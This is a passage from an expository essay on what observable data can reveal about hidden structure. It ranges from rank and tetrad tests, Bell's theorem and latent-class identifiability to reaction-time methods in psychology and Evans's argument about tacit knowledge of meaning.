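No list of sentences can refute the claim that speakers of the a-language group its symbols to the right instead of the left. But outputs can refute some more general claims about hidden structure. A modeller may say only that a box has two hidden states, or that one hidden ability affects the scores on four tests, without giving the hidden values. Some claims of this kind rule out certain results whatever the hidden values are, so observing one of those results refutes the claim.

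### Too few hidden states

Suppose a box has three inputs and three outputs, and the input affects the output only through a hidden state h. The input x fixes the probability of each hidden state, and the hidden state fixes the probability of each output y:

P(y | x) = Σₕ P(h | x) P(y | h).

Each row of the input–output table is then a weighted average of the hidden states' output probabilities. If the box has k hidden states, the table is the product of a matrix with k columns and a matrix with k rows, so its rank is at most k. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be built by scaling and adding the others.

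| Input | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With two hidden states, all three rows would have to lie on one straight line. The rows for inputs 1 and 2 determine that line, and both give output 3 a probability of 0.1, so every point on the line does too. Input 3 gives output 3 a probability of 0.8, so its row is off the line, and no box with two hidden states could produce this table.

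If the third row is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) instead, it lies halfway between the other two, and the table no longer rules out two hidden states. The states could have the output probabilities of the first two rows, with input 3 leading to each state half the time. But they could also have the output probabilities (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.9, 0.1), with input 1 leading to the first state eight times in nine and input 2 leading to it once in nine. The table therefore doesn't determine the states' output probabilities.

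A model with enough hidden states can fit any set of output probabilities. The modeller can give each input its own state, which produces each output with the probability observed for that input, or give each output its own state. To refute a model with k hidden states, an experimenter therefore needs more than k inputs and more than k outputs.

Because of sampling error, the rows of a measured three-by-three table almost never fall exactly on a line, so the table will nearly always have rank 3 even when the box has two hidden states. The experimenter therefore has to test whether the rows are further from a line than chance would produce. Suppose the true third row is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is off the line by 0.1 in its last entry. With 20 trials per input, this gap is about one standard error (the typical size of a chance error), which is no evidence against two states. With 1,000 trials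 per input, it is about seven standard errors.

A table can also need more hidden states than its rank, because probabilities can't be negative. *Probability matrices, non-negative rank, and parameterizations of mixture models* (2009) gives a matrix of rank 3 that needs four hidden states. This can happen when four inputs and four outputs form a ring. Input 1 gives output 1 or 2, input 2 gives 2 or 3, input 3 gives 3 or 4, and input 4 gives 4 or 1, each with equal probability. Rows 1 and 3 have the same sum as rows 2 and 4, so the rank is 3. But suppose input 1 produced output 1 through the same hidden state that input 2 used to produce output 2. Input 2 would then sometimes produce output 1, which never happens. A similar conflict arises for every pair of inputs, so the box needs four states.

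The smallest number of hidden states that fits a table exactly is the table's non-negative rank, which is harder to compute than ordinary rank. *Learning Hidden Markov Models using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2008) notes that computing it is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for all large tables.

*Restricted Hidden Cardinality Constraints in Causal Models* (Zjawin, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2021) applies non-negative rank to claims about causes. In its example, two quantities each take the value 0, 1 or 2. They never match, and the six remaining combinations are equally common. The table of their joint probabilities has non-negative rank 3, so a hidden common cause with only two values can't explain it alone. An investigator who knows that the common cause has two values can therefore conclude that one quantity also influences the other directly. The test can't distinguish a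 common cause from a hidden step between the two quantities, since both imply the same bound.

Zjawin and colleagues also found a model that always passes the rank test but can still be refuted by data. Suppose two lamps always agree, and a modeller explains this by a visible switch and a hidden cause that has two possible values and is independent of the switch. For each position of the switch, the table for the lamps is two by two, so its rank can't exceed 2. Since the lamps always agree and neither affects the other, the switch and the hidden cause must together determine whether they are on. At each position of the switch, the lamps must therefore be on always, never, or exactly when the hidden cause has one particular value. If they are on 60% of the time with the switch up and 80% with it down, the model is false, because the hidden cause's two values would have to occur 60% and 40%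 of the time with the switch up but 80% and 20% with it down, and so would depend on the switch.

The rank test depends most on the assumption that the input can affect the output only through the hidden states. A box with two hidden states and a wire directly from input to output could produce any table. A table of rank 3 therefore rules out two hidden states only if there is no such wire. Similar reasoning about dimensions applies to three-dimensional colour matching and to the width of a language model's hidden layer.

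### One factor behind four tests

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor underlies people's performance on different mental tests, along with a specific factor for each test. In the linear version of this model, a person's score on test i is

Xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ,

where g is the general factor, λᵢ is the test's loading on it, and eᵢ is everything specific to the test. Suppose g and all the scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with one another. When one multiplies two scores and averages over people, only the term with g² survives, so the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give these correlations:

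| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.42 |

There are three ways to divide the four tests into two pairs. Multiplying the correlations for the two pairs gives the same number each time:

r₁₂r₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
r₁₃r₂₄ = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
r₁₄r₂₃ = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

Each product contains every loading once, so the three are equal whatever the loadings are. The model therefore predicts that the differences between them, called tetrads, are all zero. Suppose tests 3 and 4 both involve vocabulary and have a correlation of 0.6 instead of 0.42. The first product becomes 0.432 while the others stay at 0.3024, which refutes the single-factor model. In a sample the products will differ somewhat by chance, but statisticians have tests for whether the differences are too large to be due to chance.

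The tetrad test is a rank test applied to correlations. The difference r₁₃r₂₄ − r₁₄r₂₃ is the determinant of the two-by-two table of correlations of tests 1 and 2 with tests 3 and 4, and it is zero when that table has rank 1 or less. For two factors, *Algebraic Factor Analysis* discusses the corresponding three-by-three determinants and "pentads", which involve five tests.

Spearman and others claimed that zero tetrads were sufficient as well as necessary for a single factor. According to *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013), H. B. Heywood proved in 1931 that they aren't sufficient in general. Suppose test 1 has correlations of 0.77, 0.66 and 0.55 with tests 2, 3 and 4, and the other three correlations are 0.42 (tests 2 and 3), 0.35 (2 and 4) and 0.30 (3 and 4). The products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ are all 0.231, so the tetrads are zero. But under the model, the square of test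 1's loading is r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 1.21, so the factor would have to explain 121% of the variance in test 1's scores.

Even when the loadings are possible, other structures can pass the tetrad test. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) points out that all three tetrads are also zero if one hidden cause affects three of the measures and another affects the fourth, no matter how the two causes are related. If test 4 has a loading of 0.8 on a second ability, and this ability has a correlation of 0.75 with the first, the table of correlations is the same as if test 4 had a loading of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 on the first. Two hidden causes with two tests each are easier to detect, because in general only one tetrad is then zero.

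Godfrey Thomson's model, which has no general ability, can also pass. If the four tests draw on 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the model's independent components, the expected correlation between tests 1 and 2 is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, and the other correlations also match the table. With enough components, chance differences in overlap are negligible.

A failed tetrad test doesn't always rule out a single hidden cause. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) stresses that the classical test depends on linearity. Suppose g is symmetric around zero, tests 1 and 2 depend on g, and tests 3 and 4 depend on g². The tests are correlated within each pair but not between pairs, so the product of the two within-pair correlations is positive and the other two products are zero. The tetrad test fails even though g is the only common cause. The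 failure refutes a model with a single linear factor and uncorrelated specific parts.

### Bell's theorem

In 1964, the physicist John Bell found a way to test hidden states without limiting their number or assuming that they relate linearly to the outputs. He was investigating whether hidden properties of particles could explain the predictions of quantum mechanics, which gives only probabilities for many measurements.

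In each trial of the test, two separated boxes, A and B, each receive an input of 0 or 1 and return +1 or −1. The boxes may share any hidden state, such as a list of instructions prepared before the trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) identifies two main conditions for the derivation. Factorizability requires that, given the hidden state, each box's output depends only on its own input and is statistically independent of the other box's output. Measurement independence requires the hidden state to be independent of how the experimenters choose the inputs.

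Let E(a, b) be the average product of the two outputs when the inputs are a and b. It is 1 if the outputs always agree and −1 if they never do. In 1969, John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt derived a bound, now called the CHSH inequality, on the quantity

S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1).

Suppose the hidden state fixes box A's answers to its two inputs as A₀ and A₁, and box B's as B₀ and B₁. For that state,

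S = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

All four answers are +1 or −1. If B₀ and B₁ are equal, the second bracket is zero, and if they are opposite, the first is zero. The remaining bracket is 2 or −2, so S is also 2 or −2. Boxes that answer at random are equivalent to a random mixture of boxes with fixed answers, so their average S can't exceed 2. Averaging over hidden states can't take S above 2 either, however many there are.

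Quantum mechanics predicts values of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, if each box measures one of a pair of entangled particles. Separate descriptions of two entangled particles cannot reproduce their joint quantum state. Experiments from the 1970s onwards found violations of Bell's inequalities, but each one before 2015 left at least one loophole. In some, a signal could have carried one box's input to the other in time to affect its output.

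Others missed some of the particles, which left open the possibility that whether a box gave an output depended on its input. Suppose the boxes carry instructions that give the desired outputs for every combination of inputs except two 1s, and box A gives no output when its input is 1. If the experimenter discards trials with a missing output, the failure never appears in the data. If the instructions and the input that gets no output vary from trial to trial, the boxes could reach S = 4 in the remaining data.

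Hensen, Bernien and colleagues closed both loopholes at once in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (2015). Their boxes were single electrons in diamonds 1,280 metres apart at Delft University of Technology. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance. Choosing an input at random and preparing the measurement took at most 0.48 microseconds, and reading the electron took 3.7, so no signal travelling at the speed of light could reach the other box before its reading was finished. A third laboratory recorded a signal when the electrons had become entangled. They counted every trial with this signal, and the boxes always gave an answer.

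Hensen and colleagues ran 245 trials over 220 hours and found S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. In 196 trials (80%), the outputs disagreed if both inputs were 1 and agreed otherwise. Under Bell's conditions, the long-run rate of such trials can't exceed 75% when all four input pairs are equally common. They calculated that any model meeting these conditions would have at most a 0.039 probability of producing a violation this large, even if the boxes' outputs could depend on earlier trials and the random inputs were slightly predictable.

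That isn't overwhelming evidence by itself. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reported a second run of 300 trials, with a corresponding probability of 0.061. But less than three months after the original experiment, two other groups found violations using separated photons. The case for rejecting Bell's conditions rests much more on this agreement between different experiments than on the 245 trials.

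Bell's theorem refutes only the hidden-variable theories that satisfy its conditions. The de Broglie–Bohm theory has hidden variables and reproduces the quantum predictions, but it violates factorizability because the setting of one measuring device can affect the result at a distant one. A theory can also reject measurement independence by supposing that an earlier event influenced both the hidden state and the inputs. Hensen and colleagues excluded models in which the inputs were fixed up to 690 nanoseconds before the devices recorded them, but acknowledged that no experiment can show exactly when a random input came into existence.

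Quantum mechanics also matters for the rank test, which assumes classical hidden states. Zjawin and colleagues noted that a classical common cause needs three values to produce the table of two quantities that never match, but a shared quantum system of dimension 2 would be enough.

### Recovering a hidden variable from three outputs

Outputs can eliminate models and, with stronger assumptions, also determine how common each hidden state is and how it affects every output.

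Suppose a population contains two hidden types of people, in equal numbers, who answer yes-or-no questions. Type 1 says yes to each question with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.2. Within a type, a person's answers are independent. With only two questions, half the people say yes to each, and 34% say yes to both. The table of answers would be identical if the types instead had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 on the first question, and 0.7 and 0.3 on the second.

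A third question makes it possible to tell these models apart. Let w be the proportion of people who are type 1, and dⱼ the difference between the types' probabilities of saying yes to question j. The covariance between questions j and k, which is the proportion who say yes to both minus the proportion expected if the answers were unrelated, is

cⱼₖ = w(1 − w)dⱼdₖ.

In this population, every pair of questions has a covariance of 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, so the types must differ by the same amount on all three questions. This rules out the alternative above, but not other values of w. If 40% of people were type 1 and said yes with probability 0.867, and the rest said yes with probability 0.255, every pair of questions would give the same table, but 27.1% of people would say yes to all three questions instead of 26%. The frequency of three yeses therefore fixes w at one half and the difference between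 the types at 0.6. The only remaining choice is which type to call type 1.

Even correct assumptions may not be enough without a large sample. With 1,600 people, the gap between 26% and 27.1% is only about one standard error.

Three outputs can also refute the two-type model. The product of the three covariances is a positive number times d₁²d₂²d₃², so it can't be negative. Suppose exactly one of three lamps is lit at any time, and each is lit equally often. When one lamp is lit, the other two are off, so all three covariances are negative, and so is their product. A hidden cause with two values can't produce this pattern if the lamps have no other connection.

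Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, used a theorem of Joseph Kruskal to treat any finite number of types, r. For each of the three outputs, one makes a table with a row of output probabilities for each type. Let Iⱼ be the largest number such that every selection of that many rows from table j is linearly independent, meaning that none of the selected rows is a combination of the others. If every type has a positive probability and

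I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

then the data determine all the probabilities up to relabelling. With two types, the sum must be 6 and each Iⱼ is at most 2, so the types must differ on all three outputs.

More types require more outputs, which an investigator can combine into three groups. Allman and colleagues proved that, for r types, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no outputs are enough for almost all parameter values, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Four types therefore need no more than five outputs, and eight types no more than seven. The exceptions include cases where two types have identical output probabilities, because the proportion of each type then can't be determined separately.

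Even when a model has fewer parameters than its output table has free entries, the table may not determine them uniquely. For example, a model with three types and four yes-or-no outputs has 14 parameters, and the table of those outputs has 15 free entries. But the tables this model can produce form a space of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameters can produce the same table.

Similar results hold for hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and emit an output from each. The outputs before, during and after a given moment are independent of one another given the hidden state at that moment, so they can serve as the three groups. Seven consecutive outputs are enough for almost all such models with four hidden states if each output has two possible values, and five are enough if it has three.

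These results rely most on the assumption that answers are independent within each type. If two questions have nearly the same wording, people will tend to answer both the same way, even within a type, and the calculation will wrongly attribute this agreement to differences between types. Allman and colleagues also assume that the number of types is known. The theorem doesn't establish what the types are, because the same table could result if everyone were alike but answered in one of two moods.

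### Translating between hidden variables

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when Alice can be sure that the hidden variable in her model is a function of the one in Bob's model, without knowing what Bob's variable is. They were interested in translating concepts between different people, between humans and AI systems, and between old and new scientific theories.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, and that each modeller's hidden variable satisfies mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Alice's variable is guaranteed to have a translation if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that one can work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. They call a hidden variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent.

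In the parity and counting boxes, let X₁ be the number of presses so far and X₂ the display. Alice's hidden variable is whether the number of presses is odd or even, and Bob's is the state of the four-state counter. Alice's variable is a natural latent, because either observable reveals it and it accounts for the whole connection between them. She can therefore recover it from Bob's, since the counter is in state 0 or 2 exactly when the number of presses is even. Bob's variable isn't a natural latent, because the display doesn't reveal whether the counter is in state 0 or 2, and he can't recover it from Alice's.

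The general argument is that X₁ and X₂ both carry Alice's variable, and Bob's variable must account for everything they share, so Bob's must contain Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, because once one is known, the other adds no information about it. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of each observable separately.

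Spearman's g doesn't satisfy redundancy for two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, because neither score determines a person's ability exactly. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the two observables are independent given that shared value.

Approximate natural latents are more common, and Wentworth and Lorell proved that their results still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. If a die has an unknown bias, you can learn little about it from a single roll, but the first 500 rolls and the last 500 will give nearly the same estimate. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent for the two batches. Temperature is similar in a gas at equilibrium, because it can be measured in any sizeable region, and once it is known, the detailed states of well-separated regions are nearly independent.

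The guarantee depends mainly on Bob accepting mediation for the same pair of observables. If he thinks X₁ affects X₂ directly, his hidden variable doesn't have to explain their connection, so it may contain nothing that corresponds to Alice's.

Even a perfect translation leaves some questions about the inside open. In the boxes that double and add, let X₁ be the input and X₂ the output. The middle values, 2x in box one and x + 1 in box two, are both natural latents because each can be calculated from either the input or the output. Halving box one's middle value and adding 1 gives box two's. By the theorem, any hidden variable that satisfies mediation contains this information, but an engineer can't use the theorem to determine whether the middle value is 6 or 4 when the input is 3.

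## What do timing, errors and damage add?

An engineer can list the inputs and outputs of the boxes that double and add, but can also time how long they take to produce an output and see what happens when a part breaks. Psychologists have used both kinds of evidence, along with people's mistakes, to study mental processes they can't observe.

### Adding up reaction times

To estimate how long a mental process takes, the nineteenth-century Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people on a task that included the process and on one that didn't, and took the difference. This estimate can be wrong because removing the process may change how people do the rest of the task.

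Saul Sternberg avoided the problem in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) by changing how long a process takes instead of removing it. Suppose people see a digit and have to say a number aloud. The digit is either clear or blurred, and they must say either the digit itself or the next number up. Their mean reaction times, in milliseconds, are:

| | Clear digit | Blurred digit |
|---|---|---|
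| Say the digit | 500 | 540 |
| Say the next number | 530 | 570 |

Blurring adds 40 ms under both instructions, and the harder instruction adds 30 ms whether or not the digit is blurred. The interaction, which is the difference between the two effects of blurring, is

(570 − 530) − (540 − 500) = 0.

We would expect this if people first identify the digit and then choose a response, and if blurring affects only the first stage and the instruction only the second. The total time is then the sum of the stage durations. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the two delays add, however much each stage varies from trial to trial.

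If both factors affected the same stage, their delays would not necessarily add. Suppose a stage that normally takes 100 ms takes 1.4 times as long with a blurred digit and 1.3 times as long with the harder instruction. Each factor alone has the same effect as before, but together they lengthen the stage to 182 ms. The last entry in the table becomes 582 ms, and the interaction is 12 ms.

An experiment could easily miss an interaction of that size. If each of the four means has a standard error of 5 ms, the interaction has a standard error of 10 ms. According to Townsend's *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), many studies found additive effects, but some may have had too little statistical power.

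Selective influence is the assumption that each factor affects only one stage. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, argued that an experimenter doesn't have to establish it before drawing any conclusion from additive times. He treated stages and selective influence as two parts of one hypothesis, which additive times support without proving.

Sternberg was replying to Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney, who had timed people naming the colour in which a word was printed. The strength of the colour and the conflict between the colour and the word had additive effects on naming time. Stafford and Gurney claimed that a simulated single process could produce the same result. Sternberg checked their simulation and found that, at five increasing strengths of colour, a conflicting word took 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 arbitrary units longer than a neutral one. These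 differences would all be equal if the effects were additive, so the simulation wasn't a counterexample.

McClelland raised a more serious difficulty in 1979. In his cascade model, each process continuously passes partial results to the next, so the processes overlap. He found that factors affecting the rates of two different processes should still have additive effects, while factors affecting the rate of the same process should tend to interact.

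A simple chain shows how this can happen. Suppose each process moves towards the level of its input at a fixed rate, and a person responds when the last process reaches a set level. The slowest process has a time constant of 200 ms, the time it needs to cover about 63% of the distance to a steady input. If the response comes late enough, a faster process with time constant τ delays it by approximately

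200 ln(200 / (200 − τ)) ms.

Raising τ from 50 to 80 increases this delay from about 58 ms to 102 ms. The formula doesn't contain the time constants of any other fast processes, so slowing one of them adds a further delay. The times are additive even though no process waits for another to finish.

Sternberg replied that in every rival model of this kind so far, additivity still came from distinct processes that different factors affected separately. Additive times therefore remain good evidence for two separately modifiable processes, but weaker evidence that one finishes before the other starts.

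### Parallel processes that look serial

In 1966, Sternberg had people memorise a short list and then decide whether a test item was on it. Their reaction times rose in a straight line with the length of the list. He concluded that people compared the test item with the remembered items one at a time.

Suppose a single comparison takes 40 ms on average and has an exponential distribution, so that its chance of finishing in the next millisecond doesn't depend on how long it has already run. If a person must complete every comparison, the average total times are:

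| Items | One at a time | All at once, full speed | All at once, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 73 | 120 |
| 4 | 160 | 83 | 160 |

When two comparisons both run at full speed, the first finishes after 20 ms on average and the other needs a further 40 ms. The total rises more and more slowly as the list grows, and Sternberg used this difference from the serial model to reject parallel models. But in the last column, the comparisons share a fixed capacity. Four unfinished comparisons each run at a quarter of full speed, and when one finishes, the other three divide its share. The average wait for the next comparison to finish is therefore always 40 ms, as in the serial model. The two models also have the same full distribution of total times, so collecting more data of this kind wouldn't distinguish them.

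Townsend, who had proved equivalences of this sort in the 1970s, concluded that a rising straight line is evidence of limited capacity, which may or may not come from serial processing. A flat line can be much stronger evidence for parallel processing. He complained that psychologists still inferred serial processing from straight lines, sometimes arguing that it was the simpler explanation. He warned that people soon take such a convention for a fact once nobody contests it.

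Other experiments can distinguish between many of the models. Suppose every item in a display is a target and people may respond as soon as they find one. A serial searcher takes 40 ms for any number of items, since the first item is always enough. If people process all the items in parallel at full speed, the average falls from 40 ms with one item to 20 with two and 10 with four. Faster responses to larger displays are therefore evidence against the usual serial model. If responses don't get faster, the result is inconclusive, because the parallel model with shared capacity also predicts 40 ms for any number of items. Townsend judged that studies using this method had mostly supported parallel processing.

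He also described tests of accuracy, in which an experimenter shows five items together for 200 ms or one after another for 40 ms each. A serial process has about 40 ms for each item in both conditions, so accuracy should be similar. A parallel process has 200 ms for each item in the first condition and 40 ms in the second, so accuracy should be lower in the second. Such experiments also favoured parallel processing.

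Errors can also help distinguish serial from parallel processing. If a display disappears while someone is processing letters serially, at most one letter should be partly processed. A parallel process can leave several letters partly processed, so a person may confuse several of them with similar letters on the same trial. But someone who switches rapidly between unfinished letters may make the same errors, so this test can't distinguish rapid switching from parallel processing.

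### Two dots, bright or dim

In 1995, Townsend and Georgie Nozawa used Sternberg's factorial method to test for both serial and parallel processing. *Systems factorial technology with R* (Houpt, Blaha and colleagues, 2013) explains the design with a task in which people watch for two dots, one above and one below the centre of a screen. Each dot can be bright or dim. In one version people respond if they see either dot, and in the other only if they see both.

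Suppose it takes exactly 100 ms to detect a bright dot and 150 ms to detect a dim one. The table gives the time for each arrangement of the two processes when both dots appear. The interaction is again the delay from dimming one dot when the other is dim, minus the delay from dimming it when the other is bright.

| Arrangement | Both bright | One dim | Both dim | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
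| Serial, both dots needed | 200 | 250 | 300 | 0 |
| Serial, either dot enough | 100 | 125 | 150 | 0 |
| Parallel, both dots needed | 100 | 150 | 150 | −50 |
| Parallel, either dot enough | 100 | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Coactive | 50 | 60 | 75 | +5 |

When a parallel process needs both dots, the slower detection determines the response. Once one dot is dim, dimming the other adds no further delay, so the interaction is negative. When either dot is enough, the faster detection determines the response, so dimming has no effect until both dots are dim. The 125 in the second row is an average, because the person is equally likely to check either dot first. A coactive process pools the evidence from both dots into one total and responds when the total is high enough.

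The sign of the interaction doesn't separate the two serial arrangements, or the coactive process from the parallel one that needs only one dot. Townsend and Nozawa therefore used the full distribution of times. Let S(t) be the proportion of trials on which a person has not yet responded at time t. The same contrast at each moment is

C(t) = S(both dim) − S(upper dim) − S(lower dim) + S(both bright).

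The total area under this curve equals the interaction between the mean times. In the first row of the table, C is −1 between 200 and 250 ms and +1 between 250 and 300 ms. In the second row, C is always zero. For the coactive process, C is negative for 10 ms and then positive for 15 ms.

If the two detections run independently in parallel and either is enough, the person has not responded only if both are unfinished. Write u and l for the probabilities that detection of the upper and lower dots is unfinished at time t when they are bright, and u′ and l′ for the probabilities when they are dim. Then

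C(t) = u′l′ − u′l − ul′ + ul = (u′ − u)(l′ − l).

Dimming makes an unfinished detection more likely, so neither bracket is negative, and C can't be negative at any time. If both dots are needed, a similar calculation shows that C can't be positive. These results don't require any particular distribution of detection times. Houpt (2012) listed the positive and negative parts that a statistical test should find for each of the five arrangements. Together, those parts and the mean interaction distinguish all five.

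The model with shared capacity, which mimicked a serial search above, does not always do so now. Suppose detection times are exponential, with full-speed averages of 100 ms for a bright dot and 150 ms for a dim one, and each detection runs at half speed when there are two dots. If detecting either dot is enough, the average times are 100 ms for two bright dots, 120 ms for one of each and 150 ms for two dim dots, which gives an interaction of +10 ms. A serial model could produce the same averages if people checked the brighter dot first 60% of the time. But dimming one dot would then affect the order of the search as well as the time needed to detect that dot, so selective influence would fail.

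Selective influence implies that dimming a dot should never raise the proportion of early responses. Experimenters can check this, but the check can't detect every failure of selective influence. Houpt and colleagues give the example of a face, where seeing more detail on the left side also tells a person something about the right. They also note that people may use different arrangements for different tasks, and that some patients check both sources even when one would be enough.

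*A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) extended Sternberg's approach to tasks that combine serial and parallel processes, using a method from engineering for scheduling projects. If a process normally finishes 30 ms before the next step needs its result, slowing it by 20 ms has no effect on the response, while slowing it by 50 ms delays the response by 20 ms. Schweickert could use such effects to recover part of the order in which the processes ran.

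### Models that can fit any response times

Many models of quick decisions specify how evidence builds up over time. In a diffusion model, the total evidence drifts noisily until it reaches either of two boundaries, one for each response. In a linear ballistic accumulator, each response has its own total, which rises in a straight line, and the first total to reach a threshold determines the response. In both models, the rate of growth can vary from trial to trial.

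In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved that if this variation can take any form, both models can match every possible pattern of choices and response times, so no data could refute them. For example, suppose the accumulator's threshold is 100 and a person's responses take 400, 500 and 800 ms equally often. The modeller can reproduce these times by assuming that the chosen response's total grows at 0.25, 0.2 or 0.125 per millisecond, equally often, and can reproduce the choices by giving the other total a lower rate each time.

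The predictions of the usual models must therefore come from assumptions such as a normal distribution of growth rates, which modellers had tended to treat as details. Jones and Dzhafarov found that assumptions about selective influence, such as that one manipulation changes only the threshold, added no restriction, except for the assumption that telling people to hurry doesn't change their growth rates. They considered that assumption questionable on theoretical grounds.

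*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) replied that nobody in over half a century had proposed a model with unlimited distributions, because it would be unfalsifiable. Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014), in *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model*, objected that the all-purpose version removes most of the noise within each trial, which is the main source of variable response times in the standard model. These replies are a good defense of the models that psychologists use, which can fail and sometimes do. But a good fit is still evidence for the whole model, including its assumed distributions. Anyone who wants to credit the fit to the accumulation of evidence in particular needs a separate reason for assuming those distributions.

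One response to these difficulties is to measure something during the delay. In *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (2016), Anderson, Zhang and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people decided whether they recognised pairs of words. They used a statistical model to look for brief peaks in the signal on each trial, and proposed that each peak marked the start of a stage. The lead author, John Anderson, had argued in the 1970s that only physiology could settle the dispute about mental images. Here the physiological signal narrows down the possible stages, but the link between a peak and a stage is itself a hypothesis.

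### Breaking the boxes

Damage can be informative even when timing isn't. Suppose a broken part of an arithmetic box passes on whatever number it receives. For an input of 3, the two boxes then return:

| Failed part | Box one (doubles, then adds 2) | Box two (adds 1, then doubles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Doubling | 5 | 4 |
| Addition | 6 | 6 |

If doubling fails, one output is enough to tell the boxes apart, but if addition fails, both boxes only double their input, so more outputs won't distinguish them.

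An engineer who doesn't know which part has failed can still identify the box from an output of 5 or 4 if the table lists every way the box can break. If the addition can be off by any amount, box two might subtract 0.5 instead of adding 1, and also return 5. Testing the damaged box on more inputs distinguishes the two faults. For an input of 10, box one without doubling returns 12, while box two with the faulty addition returns 19.

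### A hundred sentences or twenty words

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans applied similar reasoning to the question that had divided Quine and Chomsky, whether speakers can follow one of two equivalent sets of rules without being able to state those rules. He imagined a language with only ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence consists of one name and one predicate, as in "Ann sings", so there are 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Another might know the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Both understand every sentence, so testing them on the whole language can't show which speaker uses the rule.

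But the two speakers should differ in how they learn. Suppose both hear a new name, Kay, in the sentence "Kay sings", and someone explains what the sentence means. The speaker who knows the parts can work out who Kay is and understand the other nine sentences about her, while the speaker with a list has to be taught each of those nine separately.

They should also differ in what they lose. If the second speaker forgets the name "Ann", all ten sentences about Ann go at once. If the first speaker lost ten sentences at random, the probability that they would all share a name or a predicate is

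20 / C(100, 10) ≈ 1 / 870,000,000,000,

where C(100, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten sentences from 100.

Losses from a list aren't always random, however. Suppose the first speaker keeps the list in a notebook, with all the sentences about Ann on one page. Tearing out that page would produce the same pattern of loss as forgetting a single word. Revision can separate the two cases. If both speakers learn from one sentence that "Ann" refers to a different woman, the second will change how they understand the other nine, while the first has to correct every entry on the page. No single pattern is decisive, but if the speaker had only a list, it would be hard to explain why learning, loss and revision all affected the same groups of sentences.

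Evans described the second speaker's knowledge as a set of dispositions, one for each word. Martin Davies made the condition more explicit in 1987. A theory of meaning derives what each sentence means from a few basic statements, and Davies required the causes inside the speaker to have the same structure as those derivations. If a theory uses the statement "'Ann' refers to Ann" to derive the meaning of ten sentences, a single state in the speaker must help explain why the speaker understands each of them. On this account, the notebook page doesn't count as knowledge of a name, because a different entry explains the understanding of each sentence.

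Davies also asked whether this standard could separate two nearly identical theories. One has 21 statements, including a separate one for the rule that combines names and predicates. The other builds the rule into each of the ten predicates and needs only 20. If the rule is a separate state, damage to it could stop the speaker understanding any sentence while leaving their knowledge of each word intact. If each predicate has its own version of the rule, no single injury should have that effect.

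Critics object that a common cause need not be knowledge of what a word means, since a switch that controls ten lamps is also a common cause and knows nothing. Evans himself accepted that such states are unlike ordinary beliefs. Someone who believes that a liquid is poisonous can use the belief to avoid drinking it, to warn a friend or to harm an enemy, but whatever underlies a speaker's grasp of "Ann" may serve only to interpret sentences. The objection is a convincing reason to think that "knowledge" may be the wrong word, but it doesn't affect the claim that a single state lies behind the ten sentences, and that is the claim that learning, loss and revision can test.

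### Is there a level between meaning and sound?

Psychologists have spent decades on a real dispute of this kind. When someone sees a picture of a sheep and says "sheep", they start with a meaning and finish with a sequence of sounds. According to *The ability to speak* (Levelt, 1995), the concept of a sheep first activates a lemma, a representation of the word's grammatical properties, such as being a noun. Selecting the lemma then activates the lexeme, which holds the word's sounds.

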